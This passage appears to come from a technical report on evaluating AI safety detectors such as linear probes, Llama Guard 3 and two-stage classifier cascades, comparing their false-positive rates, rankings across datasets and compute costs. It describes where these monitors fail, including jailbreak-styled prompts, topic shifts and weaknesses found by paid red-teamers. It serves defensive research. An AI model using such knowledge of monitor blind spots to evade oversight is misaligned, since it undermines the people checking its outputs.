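A change of benign prompts can also change which detector is ahead. Mishra and colleagues repeated their comparison with only one kind of benign prompt setting the FPR at a time. The table shows how many percentage points more harmful prompts each detector caught than the models' own refusals did:

| Benign prompts that set the FPR | Linear probe | Small network on embeddings | Llama Guard 3 |
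|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests in a jailbreak | −7.9 | +0.8 | +6.4 |
| Instructions with alarming words | +47.1 | +3.4 | +3.1 |
| Both kinds | −2.0 | +1.2 | +6.8 |

The linear probe is last in the first row and far ahead in the second. Its training data included many harmless requests with alarming wording, and it learned not to flag them. The network on embeddings was trained on the same data but did not learn this nearly as well. However, the threshold that produced the 47-point gain also made the probe flag 59% of harmless requests written as jailbreaks, while the models refused 4% of them. A developer whose users write few jailbreaks might accept these false positives.

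Thresholds carry over to new datasets even less well than rankings do. In the same study, the linear probe flagged 35% of the benign reworded prompts and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%, at thresholds where each flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. At their default thresholds, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

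A change of topic can similarly weaken detectors of outputs. Llama's probe for sycophancy about facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on new conversations about facts but only 0.61 on conversations about opinions. For Gemma, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.91. Baez and colleagues tested this transfer only for probes, so it is unclear whether the AUROC of word counts would have fallen more or less.

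Górski and colleagues found that the ranking of neural classifiers can also reverse from one test to another. On a Polish cyberbullying test, their network had an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.46 for HerBERT-PL-Guard, a classifier of the same size, and 0.26 for the larger Qwen3Guard. On a general test of harmful Polish text, HerBERT-PL-Guard had 0.82, Qwen3Guard 0.77 and their own network 0.56. The order changed partly because the second test's categories match those HerBERT-PL-Guard learned. A paired statistical test on either dataset could confirm the gap there but would not predict the gap on the other.

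### A cheap detector first, a larger one second

A developer can also use both kinds of detector. In a two-stage system, a detector that uses little computation checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a larger one, which determines whether to block them. The first detector can have a fairly high FPR, because a false alarm only adds some computation, but it needs a very high TPR, because the second detector never checks what the first one lets through.

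Cunningham and colleagues built two such systems to judge whole exchanges (a prompt and its response). In the earlier one, both stages were language models. The first used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the system uses 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units on average, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The system used 5.4 times less compute than their previous single classifier. A newer second-stage model alone gave a threefold saving, so the two-stage design contributed only a factor of about 2.

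The first stage used most of the remaining compute, so they replaced it with a linear probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. The average compute should then be about 0.055 units, 8 times less than before, which matches the reduction they report. The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the single classifier.

The final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on real traffic. An older system by some of the same researchers flagged 0.38%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the final system's FPR on that traffic was at most about 0.05%. These rates do not measure how many harmful exchanges it missed.

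The evidence on misses comes mainly from people paid to attack the systems. They found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier, which is almost the same rate. But with so few discoveries, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is about 0.16 to 10, even if every attempt was independent, so the two-stage system could be much safer or much less safe than the single classifier.

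In the final system, the second stage combines the scores of a probe and a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on stored examples of attacks, probes did about as well as small fine-tuned classifiers, and combining the two did better than either alone. The two kinds of detector apparently make different mistakes, so a probe can be worth adding even if it is no better than the classifier.

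If the second stage is the detector that would otherwise run alone, at the same threshold, adding a first stage can only lower the TPR. For example, if the second detector alone would catch 80 of 100 harmful outputs and the first stage passes on 95% of those 80, the system catches 76. The developer therefore needs to test how many fewer harmful outputs the two-stage system catches, rather than whether it catches more, which makes this a non-inferiority question.
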